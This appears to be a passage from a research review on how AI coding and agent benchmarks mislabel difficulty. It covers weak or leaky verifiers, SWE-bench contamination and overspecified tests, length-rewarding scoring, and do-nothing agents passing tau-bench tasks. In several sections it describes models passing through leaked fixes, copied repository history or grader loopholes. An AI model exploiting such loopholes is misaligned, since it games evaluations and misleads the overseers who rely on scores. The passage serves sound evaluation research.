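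### Faulty verifiers

Even accurate labels will correlate weakly with pass rates if the verifiers are bad. Ivison and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review 14,601 generated tasks. It judged that 76.4% had verifiers too weak to enforce a correct solution and that another 10.9% leaked the answer in the starting environment. Both faults let a model pass without solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote most of the faulty tasks, but nobody reviewed the tasks again to measure how many faults remained.

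Forced failures also occur. In one *SETA* task, an agent had to write a report on archived files, and GPT-5.4 failed the same two tests in all five attempts. The tests required exact names, such as "archived_successfully", that were not in the instruction. The reference solution passed because one model had written both the solution and the tests, using the same unstated names. Shen and colleagues caught the fault by having a separate model read the failed attempts.

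Faults of this kind can make a task look hard. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a collection of software repair tasks, and judged that 74% of the tasks a model never solved had tests that reject correct solutions, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) predicts difficulty before any agent runs. If a task turns out much harder than predicted, its grader may be broken or the task may be impossible.

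The audit does not show how much of the weak correlation comes from bad labels and how much from bad verifiers.

### Work and depth

Many papers on terminal agents measure a task's length by the number of turns an agent takes, where a turn consists of sending a batch of commands and reading the output. This count depends partly on the agent's habits, since a cautious agent may check every command while another puts them all in one script. Huang and colleagues therefore describe a task by two quantities borrowed from parallel computing.

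Work is the smallest number of operations that complete the task when the state of the environment is already known. Depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one output before choosing the next commands. Changing ten unrelated settings takes ten operations, but one script can make all the changes, so the depth is 1. Depth grows when, for example, fixing one unfamiliar error reveals another that the agent could not have predicted. If the agent can foresee the possible outcomes, it can write one script that handles them all, and the depth does not increase.

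Formally, depth is

D* = min over π of max over e of n(π, e)

where π is a strategy for choosing commands, e is a possible starting state, and n is the number of turns the strategy needs from that state. The possible states differ only in details that the instruction leaves open, such as software versions. Taking the maximum prevents a lucky guess about those details from making the task look shallow.

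Nobody can calculate these minimums for real tasks, so the audit estimates them. For work, it counts the lines in the reference solution, leaving out blank lines and comments. TMax has no published reference solutions, so there it counts the lines of commands in a successful attempt. Estimating depth takes several steps:

1. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempts the task twice without a tight turn limit. If both attempts fail, the task gets no depth estimate.
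2. If an attempt passes, the model tries again under limits of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 turns, starting with the lowest. The instruction states the limit, and the software stops the agent when it reaches it. The model gets up to two attempts at each limit.
3. A second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, tries limits below the first model's result.
4. The smallest limit under which either model passes is the estimated depth.

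This works only if the models combine commands when they are short of turns. To check, Huang and colleagues wrote tasks with ten simple steps that an agent could complete with a script in two or three turns. Under a three-turn limit, both models passed all 12 runs, while the older DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed none because it worked through the steps one or two turns at a time. As a control, they encrypted each step with the answer to the previous one, so that every step needed its own turn. No model passed the six-step version in three turns.

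### Results of the audit

The audit sampled 734 tasks from six existing datasets. FACET combines packaged skills into scenarios, and RST lengthens existing tasks by rewriting them repeatedly. The table counts a task as solved if DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed it at least once without a tight limit. Work and turns are medians over solved tasks, and turns are counted from runs without a tight limit.

| Dataset | Tasks sampled | Tasks solved | Solved tasks with depth 3 or less | Work (lines) | Turns |
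|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 100 | 94 | 100% | 58 | 5 |
| FACET | 210 | 53 | 92% | 204 | 7 |
| SETA | 100 | 91 | 98% | 25 | 5 |
| RST | 200 | 58 | 79% | 119 | 7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 | 37 | 89% | 44 | 8 |
| TerminalWorld-Verified | 85 | 68 | 90% | 11 | 9 |

The first four datasets are synthetic, and 94% of their 296 solved tasks pass within three turns. In TMax and SETA, nearly nine in ten solved tasks have a depth of 1, so a model can send every command without reading any output. Models make up for the missing output by reasoning more, and on tasks of depth 1 they wrote about twice as much text under the one-turn limit as without it.

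The tasks in the two human-curated datasets are also mostly shallow, with about 90% passing within three turns. Synthetic and human-curated tasks differ more in the amount of work, with medians of 68 and 17 lines respectively. Asking a model for longer tasks seems to have produced tasks with more operations but little extra need to investigate.

To test whether depth predicts difficulty, Huang and colleagues compared it with other models' published pass rates on the two human-curated datasets. Deeper tasks may also involve more work, so they used a partial correlation, which removes the effect of a third variable:

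r(D, P given W) = [r(D, P) − r(D, W) r(P, W)] / √( [1 − r(D, W)²] [1 − r(P, W)²] )

Here D is depth, P is pass rate, W is work, and each r on the right is a rank correlation. Suppose depth correlates with pass rate at −0.40 and with work at 0.50, and work correlates with pass rate at −0.30. The partial correlation between depth and pass rate, controlling for work, is then −0.30, so work accounts for some of the apparent effect of depth.

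With work held fixed in this way, the correlation between depth and pass rate was −0.31 over the 105 solved tasks in the two datasets and −0.49 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone. With depth held fixed, turn counts had no detectable correlation with pass rate (+0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.26).

Chance failures are unlikely to explain the result. They could produce a similar pattern, because the estimated depth goes up if the model fails twice under a limit that should be sufficient, and this is more likely on tasks that are difficult for other reasons. But the correlation grew stronger, to −0.43, when Huang and colleagues kept only the tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had passed in both of its first attempts.

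Depth also helps explain the human ratings. Nine of the 11 sampled Terminal-Bench tasks that their authors rated hard had a depth of at least 2, compared with 8 of the 28 rated easy or medium. But when the audit split tasks by depth and work, only those high in both had clearly lower pass rates than the rest.

### Limits of the depth measure

The estimates come from two models and one harness, the software that passes commands and outputs between a model and the terminal. Adding the second model lowered the estimate for a quarter of the existing tasks it tried, so a third model might lower some further. The harness cuts off long outputs and waits at most 60 seconds before the next turn, so reading a long file or running a slow command can add turns, and a different harness could give different depths for the same tasks. The estimate can also be too low, because each task runs from only one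 starting state and a model may guess the details correctly.

A bigger gap is that the 94% figure covers only the 296 solved tasks among the 610 sampled from the synthetic datasets. Most of the unsolved tasks are in FACET and RST, and they may be deep, broken, or difficult for some other reason. The sampling also favoured tasks that some model had already passed.

The audit's evidence that depth predicts pass rates comes from the human-curated tasks and from 105 new tasks that Huang and colleagues built to be deep. The audit did not test depth on the synthetic tasks whose labels had failed. Depth would be of little use for ranking most tasks in TMax or SETA, because nearly all of them have the same depth.

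### ERP-Bench: difficulty set by parameters

*Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) generates tasks without asking a language model for a particular difficulty. Its benchmark, ERP-Bench, has 300 tasks in enterprise resource planning software, which companies use to record orders, stock, purchases and production. Business experts helped define each workflow, and the team wrote it as a constraint program, which specifies the available decisions, the rules a plan must follow and usually a quantity to minimise, such as spending. The generator samples numbers for the program, and a solver either finds an optimal plan or rejects the sample. Code then produces the instruction, starting database, reference solution and verifier from the same solved program.

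In one easy task, four customers want 32 units in total and 27 are in stock, so a single purchase order covers the shortfall. One of the hard workflows has 20 to 32 customers, enough stock for only 28% to 42% of demand, and several parts to manufacture before final assembly.

Scores fell steeply with these changes. From the easy tier to the hard tier, the share of tasks solved in at least one of five attempts dropped from 70.5% to 22.3% for agents that wrote code, from 46.5% to 7.7% for agents using a web browser, and from 56.0% to 9.5% for agents working from screenshots. With tiers of 50 and 84 tasks, the 48-point drop for agents that wrote code is about six standard errors even for a single model, so chance cannot explain it. Rana and Ivanov report that the harder settings lowered scores for every model with every interface, though two of the twelve combinations scored zero throughout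 and so could not fall.

A parameter can track difficulty when a requested label does not, because changing the parameter changes what the agent must do. Each extra customer adds an order to fill by a deadline, and less stock means more purchases or production to plan. Asking a language model for a "hard" task works only if the model can predict what agents find difficult and build it into the task. If it can't, the task is still labeled "hard". *Tmax* also has such a parameter, in tasks that require a score above a threshold. Raising the threshold on a given task can never make it easier, because every answer that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one.

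Task parameters still need to be tested against results. In ERP-Bench, the number of manufacturing orders and the size of the constraint program were among the best predictors of failure. The ratio of stock to demand had almost no correlation with pass rates. Rana and Ivanov attribute this to the generator keeping the ratio similar across tiers.

### Other explanations for the contrast

Harder ERP-Bench tasks also have more checks, and an agent must pass every check that enforces a constraint. The last column below shows how often agents would meet every constraint if each check independently had about a 1.6% chance of failing, the rate that fits the easy tier.

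| Tier | Checks per task | Attempts meeting every constraint | Expected from number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55.8 | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| Medium | 73.0 | 25.1% | 31.6% |
| Hard | 122.8 | 11.4% | 14.4% |

This simple model reproduces most of the fall, which suggests that much of the added difficulty may come from bundling, as in the exercise of ten additions described earlier. It is only a rough guide, because one bad order can fail several checks at once and the AI models differ in ability.

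All the easy tasks involve purchasing, with no production to schedule, while the hard ones involve manufacturing. Part of the fall may therefore come from the different type of work rather than the size of the tasks. Every attempt also had a one-hour time limit, which may have affected larger tasks more.

Better grading in ERP-Bench could explain some of the contrast with the terminal datasets, where weak verifiers could be hiding a real fall in scores as tasks get harder. In ERP-Bench, the reference solution received full marks on all 300 tasks, and an agent that did nothing received zero on all of them. These checks do not rule out every grading fault, but they make it unlikely that many tasks give credit for doing nothing.

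A fair comparison of the two methods would use the same domain, verifier and models. Researchers could ask a language model for easy and hard versions of an ERP-Bench workflow, generate other versions by changing the parameters, and compare how far pass rates fall from easy to hard in each set.

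## SWE-bench Verified: leaked fixes and overly strict tests

Scores on SWE-bench Verified fall as tasks get harder, as benchmark authors hope, but faults in its tests probably account for part of the fall. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems, mostly bugs, from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, an agent receives the project's code from before the fix and the issue, the text in which someone reported the problem. The agent then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code.

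The patch must pass two groups of hidden tests. The evaluation tests come from the developers' original fix and fail until the problem is fixed. The regression tests pass both before and after that fix, and they check that the patch has not broken anything else.

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from SWE-bench, an older and larger benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers rating each task. The team removed 68.3% of the tasks because at least one annotator saw a serious fault in the issue text or the tests. From the remaining tasks, it kept as many as it could of those expected to take longest to solve, then chose the rest at random.

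The annotators also labelled each task's difficulty by estimating how long a developer would need to work out and write the fix, assuming the task had no faults. The benchmark has 194 tasks labelled as under 15 minutes, 261 as 15 minutes to an hour, 42 as one to four hours and 3 as over four hours.

Developers submit their agents' patches to a public leaderboard. According to figures in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), the 30 best submissions pass an average of about 86% of the tasks under 15 minutes, 72% of those between 15 minutes and an hour, and 38% of those over an hour.

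### Checking the time labels

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked engineers to do six of the tasks. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that four tasks labelled as taking under 15 minutes took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

Four tasks are too few to show how common such errors are. If two of four randomly chosen tasks take more than an hour, the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. The engineers may also have known the code less well than the annotators assumed. The annotators estimated how long a task would take a developer who already knew the project, and Brand and Denain note that METR did not specify how well its engineers knew the projects.

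A difficulty curve depends mainly on the order of the tasks, and the labels were more accurate about order than about times. METR's other two tasks, labelled one to four hours, each took between two and three hours, longer than any of the four short ones. By chance alone, the two tasks with the longest labels would also take the longest one time in 15. Tasks with longer labels also had larger original fixes, averaging 5 changed lines in the shortest tier, 14 in the next and 50 in the one-to-four-hour tier.

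The pass rates also limit how bad the labels can be. If half of the tasks labelled under 15 minutes were as hard for agents as the tasks over an hour, agents would pass only about 38% of that half. Even if they passed every task in the other half, the tier would average 69%, well below the observed 86%. Either fewer labels are wrong than METR's sample suggests, or the extra time people need on these tasks does not reflect how hard they are for agents.

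### BenchChecker's test for leaked fixes

The projects are public and popular, so their code is very likely to be in models' training data. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage test for this that needs only a model's text output and the project's public history.

The first stage tests whether a model trained on the project at all. It looks for snippets that occur several times in the project and contain a word that is rare in other projects and hard to guess from the code before it. The model receives the code up to that word and tries to continue it. Reproducing the word exactly counts as a hit. If a model that had never seen the project would score a hit with probability P₀, the chance of at least k hits in n tries is

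p = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) P₀ⁱ (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tries out of n. A small p is evidence that the project was in the training data. For example, P₀ was best set at about 0.08 for Python in tuning. Six hits in 20 tries would then have a probability of about 0.4%. The full version also gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words.

The second stage checks whether the fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. Training data usually includes recent copies of a project, so a fix from 2019 that was still in place in 2024 is probably in the data. BenchChecker finds the later code that corresponds to each part of the fix and measures how similar the two are. If every part has a close match, the task counts as contaminated. When the match is unclear, BenchChecker puts the later code into the old version, runs the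 task's tests, and counts the task as contaminated if they pass.

Wu and colleagues checked the method on three open models with known training data. For one of them, StarCoder2, the method detected 98% of the contaminated tasks in SWE-bench Verified and wrongly flagged 9% of the clean ones.

The first stage made no difference for commercial models, because it found every project in the training data of every closed model. The verdict on each task therefore depends only on the second stage, which never queries the model. If a task is labeled contaminated, the model probably saw the fix but may not remember it. Most clean tasks have fixes that later developers rewrote or removed, and the model may still have seen those fixes in an older copy of the code or in an online discussion.

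### Contamination by tier

Wu and colleagues compared the ten best submissions' pass rates on all tasks with their pass rates on uncontaminated tasks alone. They report that removing contaminated tasks lowers every submission's pass rate by more than 20% on tasks that take one to four hours, and by less than 10% on shorter tasks. These are relative drops, so a fall from 50% to 40% counts as 20%. In the published counts, however, one of the drops on the longer tasks is exactly 20%, and three of the ten drops on tasks under 15 minutes are between 10% and 14%.

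The table shows averages across the ten submissions. The rates on contaminated tasks come from subtracting the clean counts from the totals. The contaminated shares apply to the eight submissions that do not use GPT-5. These shares are somewhat higher for GPT-5, whose training data ended at a different date.

| Labelled time | Tasks | Share contaminated | Pass rate, all tasks | Pass rate, contaminated | Pass rate, clean |
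|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 71% | 85% | 87% | 80% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 65% | 71% | 71% | 70% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 40% | 37% | 50% | 28% |

On clean tasks alone, the gap between the shortest and longest of these tiers is about 53 points, compared with 48 on all tasks. Contamination seems to narrow this gap by only 4 or 5 points.

BenchChecker counts 40% of the longest tasks in the table as contaminated, compared with 71% of the shortest, so it gives no evidence that hard tasks are leaked more often. The method may explain the gap, because every part of a fix has to survive and long fixes have more parts. If each part had a 90% chance of surviving, a six-part fix would survive only 53% of the time.

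A leak does appear to help more on hard tasks, where pass rates are 22 points higher on contaminated tasks than on clean ones. The difference is 7 points in the shortest tier and 1 in the middle one. But agents fail more of the hard tasks to begin with, so a leak has more failures to prevent. If r is the share of failures that a leak turns into passes, then

pass rate on contaminated tasks = p + (1 − p)r

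where p is the pass rate on clean tasks. This gives r = 35% for the shortest tier, 4% for the middle tier and 31% for the longest. By this measure, a leak helps about as much on the easiest tasks as on the hardest, and the low value in the middle does not fit any steady trend.

The figure for the longest tier is based on only 17 contaminated tasks and 25 clean ones, so the 22-point difference between them could have a standard error of up to 15 points. The average submission passes 7 of the 25 clean tasks and would pass 9 if it did as well on them as on the whole tier, so the "over 20%" drop amounts to about two tasks per submission. All ten submissions show a drop, but they attempted the same tasks, and seven of them use Claude 4 models.

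Contaminated tasks may also be easier for reasons other than memorization. Short fixes are more likely to remain unchanged, so the contaminated tasks probably have smaller fixes even within a tier. Code that developers later rewrote may already have been more complicated. Comparing contaminated and clean tasks with fixes of similar length would help separate these effects from memorization.

Relative drops make the contrast between tiers look larger than it is. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to leaks, clean tasks are harder than their tier's average by 0.5 on the logistic scale with a slope of 1. A pass rate of 90% would fall to 84.5%, a relative drop of 6%, and a pass rate of 37% would fall to 26%, a relative drop of 29%. These relative drops are close to those for the shortest and longest tiers in the table, but the middle tier again doesn't fit.

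The same effect makes a trend over time harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues found that the overall drop shrank from 42.5% for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 5.2% for the best submission in 2025. They concluded that newer models generalise better. That may be right, but relative drops tend to shrink as pass rates rise, even without memorisation.

Wu and colleagues also applied the method to 128 Java tasks from a similar benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench, and reported that scores dropped by about 20% on easy tasks and 40% on medium ones. The drops are similar in percentage points, at about 7 and 8. All ten submissions scored zero on the hard tasks, so removing contaminated tasks could not lower those scores.

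### Disguising the code

A better way to test for memorisation is to keep the task the same and change only what the model might recognise. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, did this by rewording the issue, renaming files and functions, reordering the code within files and rewriting the code near the bug without changing its behaviour. They ran the tests to check that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

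Disguising the code lowered four models' pass rates on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming had the largest effect. To check whether disguised code is just harder to work with, Chen and colleagues repeated the test on tasks from after the models' release. Pass rates on those tasks held steady, although the agents needed more steps, so familiarity with the original code better explains the drop.

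Human experts also tested whether the models had memorized particular fixes, rather than just being familiar with the projects. They showed the models small pieces of each issue, without the code, and looked for details that the prompt had not given away. Every model's answers included some detail of the fix, such as which file it changed, on more than 65% of tasks. On more than 18% of tasks, they included actual lines of the fix or details of the tests.

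This is stronger evidence of memory than BenchChecker's comparison, but Chen and colleagues report results only for the whole benchmark. Running the disguised tasks separately by difficulty tier would show whether memory helps more on the hard ones.

Agents can also find a fix while working on the task, because a project's stored history may include later changes, including the official solution. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark, deletes all history after the date of the issue and blocks network access, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

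### Overspecified tests

Overly strict, or overspecified, tests have the opposite effect on the curve. They arise here because the developers wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix. In one issue, a date-selection form in the web framework Django crashes when someone enters an enormous year. To pass, the repaired code must return exactly "0-0-0". A patch fails if it stops the crash but returns what the user typed, as the form already does with other invalid dates.

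Aggarwal and Hu used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for such tests. Each judge read the issue and the tests, but not the project's code or the original fix. It had to picture competent developers who each write a correct fix without seeing the tests, and to decide whether every reasonable fix would pass. The scores run from 1 to 4:

1. The tests check what the issue describes.
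2. The tests add only what a careful reader would infer.
3. The tests insist on one of several valid outcomes, such as the exact wording of an error message.
4. The tests depend on how the fix was written, such as the name of a new internal function.

A task counts as overspecified only if both judges give it 3 or 4.

To measure the judges' errors, Aggarwal and Hu collected tasks that people had already assessed. The overspecified examples came from two earlier human audits. The sound examples were tasks that all three original annotators had approved and that at least 90% of the top 30 submissions had solved, with patches that differed from one another. Aggarwal and Hu developed the prompt on 138 of these tasks and tested it on the other 206. When the judges had to agree before a task was flagged, they flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and 4% of the sound ones. GPT-6.1 Sol alone would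 have flagged 18% of the sound tasks.

The judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23%. In the table, the flagged share rises steeply with labelled time. The pass rates are averages over the top 30 submissions, and the rates for all tasks are averages of the two columns to their right, weighted by the number of tasks.

| Labelled time | Tasks | Share flagged | Pass rate, all tasks | Pass rate, flagged | Pass rate, not flagged |
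|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 13% | 86% | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 25% | 72% | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 58% | 38% | 16% | 68% |

The gap between the shortest and longest tasks is 48 points overall but only 25 among unflagged tasks. It is also 25 among flagged tasks. The rest of the overall gap comes from the mix of tasks. In every tier, agents do about 52 points worse on flagged tasks, and the share of flagged tasks is 44 percentage points higher in the longest tier than in the shortest, so

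25 + 0.44 × 52 ≈ 48

If these tests really do reject correct patches, almost half of the fall in the difficulty curve is an artefact.

Errors by the judges are unlikely to explain the rise in flagged tasks. Correcting the shares for the measured error rates, with the method used earlier for judging models, gives 11%, 24% and 63%. The error rates might differ between tiers, since the sound examples were tasks that nearly every agent solves. But the judges would have to wrongly flag about 54% of the sound tasks in the longest tier for its true share of overspecified tasks to be only 11%.

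The rise is also plausible because a longer fix involves more choices that the issue leaves open, and so more details that a test might require.

### Why the flags are not proof

Flagged tasks may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the tests. A vague issue gives an agent less information, so a judge that flags tasks with vague issues may be picking out difficult ones. The time labels only partly rule this out, because tasks in the same tier can differ a lot in difficulty.

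The longest tier also has only 19 unflagged tasks, so the 25-point gap could have a standard error of up to 11 points, and the true gap might be less than 5 points or more than 45.

Aggarwal and Hu therefore checked whether failed patches would pass fairer tests. They took 2,186 patches from the top 30 submissions, covering 108 of the flagged tasks. Each patch had failed the evaluation tests but passed all the regression tests. Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened the evaluation tests, removing only requirements about details the issue left open. The new tests still had to reject the unrepaired code and accept both the original fix and the patches that had passed before.

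With the loosened tests, 1,331 of the patches (61%) passed. One task was to make pylint, a code-checking tool, follow a standard that puts saved data in one directory, but the test required a different directory. All 30 submissions failed the original test and passed the loosened one.

Loosening tests lets more patches pass even when the original tests were fair, so Aggarwal and Hu ran a control in which Claude Opus 5.5 loosened a requirement in tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of the failed patches, 29% then passed, most of them from five tasks. In four of those five, the patches Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them. In a second comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 did not see the judges' findings and could decline to change anything. It declined on all 79 unflagged tasks but loosened 82 of the 108 flagged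 ones, and 49% of the failed patches then passed.

The regrading shows that a specific, removable requirement had blocked most of these patches, but some may still be wrong in the part that the loosened test no longer checks. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two judges, so its agreement with them is not independent evidence. Aggarwal and Hu treat the resulting scores as upper bounds. With those scores, each submission would gain 33 to 60 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank.

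The study does not report the regraded results by tier, but they can be roughly estimated. The 30 submissions made 3,510 attempts at the flagged tasks and failed 2,434 of them. If all 1,331 newly passing patches are correct, the pass rate on flagged tasks rises from 31% to 69%, compared with 88% on unflagged tasks. If the same share of failures became passes in every tier, the tiers would score about 90%, 81% and 64%, a gap of 26 points. The control let through about half as large a share of patches, so perhaps only half of the new passes are correct, which would make the gap about 37 points. Both estimates are well below the 48-point gap, so strict tests probably widen it by roughly 10 to 20 points.

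Other tests are too weak. Aggarwal and Hu cite another team whose stronger tests rejected about 20% of the passing patches from the top 30 submissions. Weak tests give free passes, though they are less extreme than graders that accept empty answers. If weak tests are more common among hard tasks, they partly offset the effect of the overly strict tests.

### OpenAI's audits

OpenAI organised the original screening but later concluded that it had let many faulty tasks through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found that 59.4% of these tasks had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible.

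In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue did not describe. One such task came from a change that fixed three problems, but the agent sees a description of only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

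The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, where faults should be most common. It comes to 82 tasks, so 16% of the benchmark is faulty even if the other 362 tasks have no faults. The judges' 23% is higher, partly because a task can be overspecified without being nearly impossible. In 2025, Brand and Denain estimated an error rate of only 5% to 10%, after inspecting 40 of the tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved. Epoch AI, which published that estimate, now marks the benchmark as flawed.

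The audit also found leaked fixes. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced the issue text and the exact fix. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 recalled fixes from short hints. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and showed fewer signs of contamination.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after auditing the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and estimating that about 30% were broken. The audit is described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which the team then reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the second, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

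Three kinds of fault can make a correct patch fail: tests that are too strict, prompts that leave out requirements, and prompts that point towards the wrong behaviour. A fourth kind, tests that check too little, lets incomplete patches pass. The engineers chose this fourth kind as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents.

Models can pass broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or about 587 of its 731 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With the lower count of 200, it must have passed at least 56. Weak tests or leaked solutions could explain these passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because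 some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

### How a leak can offset a strict test

A leak helps a model most when a test requires details that the issue leaves out, because the leak supplies them. One Django task needs a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 passed the task, and its written reasoning included statements that the parameter might have been added around Django 4.1 and that hidden tests would check for new behaviour. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible.

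Let s be the share of overspecified tasks in a tier, k the share of those that a model passes anyway, and p its pass rate on the other tasks. Then

observed pass rate = (1 − s)p + sk

In the longest tier, s is 58% and p is 68%. If the model never guesses or remembers the missing details, k is zero and the tier scores 29%. The observed k of 16% gives the actual score of 38%. If leaks raised k to 68%, the tier would score 68%, the same as if the flagged tasks had fair tests and were otherwise no harder than the rest. The curve would look right even though more than half of the tier's tasks would be measuring memory.

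In the submissions studied so far, strict tests seem to steepen the curve by 10 to 20 points, while leaks flatten it by about 5 at most, so the two faults are far from cancelling out. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests, even a submission that used GPT-5.2 gained 60 tasks, more than any other submission.

The balance may be different for newer models. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, scores 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, so it must pass at least 86 of the 117 flagged tasks. Anthropic checked the model's patches for signs of memorisation and concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement. The model may instead have worked out the missing details from the surrounding code, which would be a skill, but not the one the time labels describe.

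Aggarwal and Hu propose an experiment that could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would ask models for the details that the tests require, first giving them only the issue and then adding the project's code. A model that gives the right details from the issue alone has probably memorised them, while one that needs the code is more likely to have inferred them.

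## Scores that do not depend on solving the task

Whether a patch passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified depends largely on whether the code works, although the tests produce the wrong result for some patches. With some other graders, the score depends mainly on something else, such as the length of an answer or whether a database has changed. Scores from these graders can rise or stay flat as tasks get harder, regardless of what the model can do.

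### SAFI: more points for longer answers

*The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026) estimates how well language models handle the written side of 35 work skills from the US Department of Labor's O*NET database. Its Skill Automation Feasibility Index (SAFI) uses 263 tasks at three levels of difficulty. Four models answered every task, and all four scored higher at each step up in difficulty.

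| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rise from easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 56.5 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 5.4 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 54.5 | 58.5 | 61.4 | 6.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 50.9 | 58.4 | 60.4 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.8 | 57.8 | 60.2 | 9.4 |
| Average | 53.2 | 59.0 | 61.0 | 7.8 |

These figures are average marks and not pass rates. A program gives each response up to 10 points: 3 for completeness, 3 for depth, 2 for quality of reasoning and 2 for a "difficulty-adjusted bonus". It also adds credit for calculations in mathematics tasks and for functional code in programming tasks. The index for a skill s is

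SAFI(s) = (100 / |M|) × Σ over m in M of [ (1 / |Tₛ|) × Σ over t in Tₛ of score(t, m) / 10 ]

where M is the set of four models, Tₛ is the set of tasks for that skill, and |M| and |Tₛ| are the sizes of those sets. The formula averages each model's marks over the tasks, averages the results over the models, and puts them on a scale from 0 to 100.

The program awards points for surface features, which Jadhav and Danve list as length, structural markers and reasoning keywords. It never checks whether an answer is correct. They chose this method to avoid the biases of models used as judges.

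The paper does not give the point thresholds, so this example uses invented ones. An answer gets 1 point for completeness if it is under 50 words, 2 points if it is 50 to 200 words, and 3 points if it is longer. It also gets a depth point for each heading, up to 3, and a reasoning point for each "because" or "therefore", up to 2. A correct 20-word answer to an easy question, with no headings or keywords, gets 1 point. A wrong 300-word answer to a hard question, with three headings and two uses of "therefore", gets 8 points. On the index's scale, the correct answer scores 10 and the wrong one 80, before any bonus.

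A much smaller effect would be enough to produce the actual rise of 7.8 on the index, which is 0.78 points out of 10. The rise would appear if about four in five answers to hard tasks earned one point more than answers to easy tasks.

Jadhav and Danve call the rise "a known artifact" of length-sensitive scoring. They say harder tasks draw longer and more structured responses, which earn more points. This is plausible, but they give no average lengths by tier to confirm it. The difficulty-adjusted bonus could also contribute, since they do not explain how the program sets it. If the bonus were 0.78 points larger for hard tasks, it would account for the whole rise even if response lengths did not differ.

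Passes awarded without solving the task can shrink the score gap between difficulty tiers but cannot reverse it if they are spread evenly over the tiers, as the formula in the first section showed. SAFI's curve can rise because the rewarded features become more common as tasks get harder.

The same scoring affects the paper's other results. Jadhav and Danve suggest that Mistral Large, which has the smallest rise, performs more consistently across difficulty levels. If the rise comes from length and formatting, the smaller rise may only mean that Mistral's style of answering changes less. Mathematics (73.2) and programming (71.8) rank highest of the 35 skills, and they are the two that Jadhav and Danve say receive extra credit. Active listening (42.2) and reading comprehension (45.5) rank lowest, perhaps because good answers to those tasks can be short. Each task has a grading rubric, and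 Jadhav and Danve released all 1,052 responses, so other researchers could mark the answers for correctness and see how the curve changes.

### τ-bench: credit for doing nothing

τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark mentioned earlier, gives the agent a company policy, a simulated customer and tools that can read or change a database. The grader compares the final database with the expected one. On some tasks it also checks whether the agent's messages contain certain text.

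The do-nothing agent described earlier passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%), and Zhu and colleagues found that it passes 6% of the retail tasks. In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking and refuse if the ticket is non-refundable. The task requires no particular text in the agent's messages, so an agent that never replies gets the same score as one that checks the booking and refuses.

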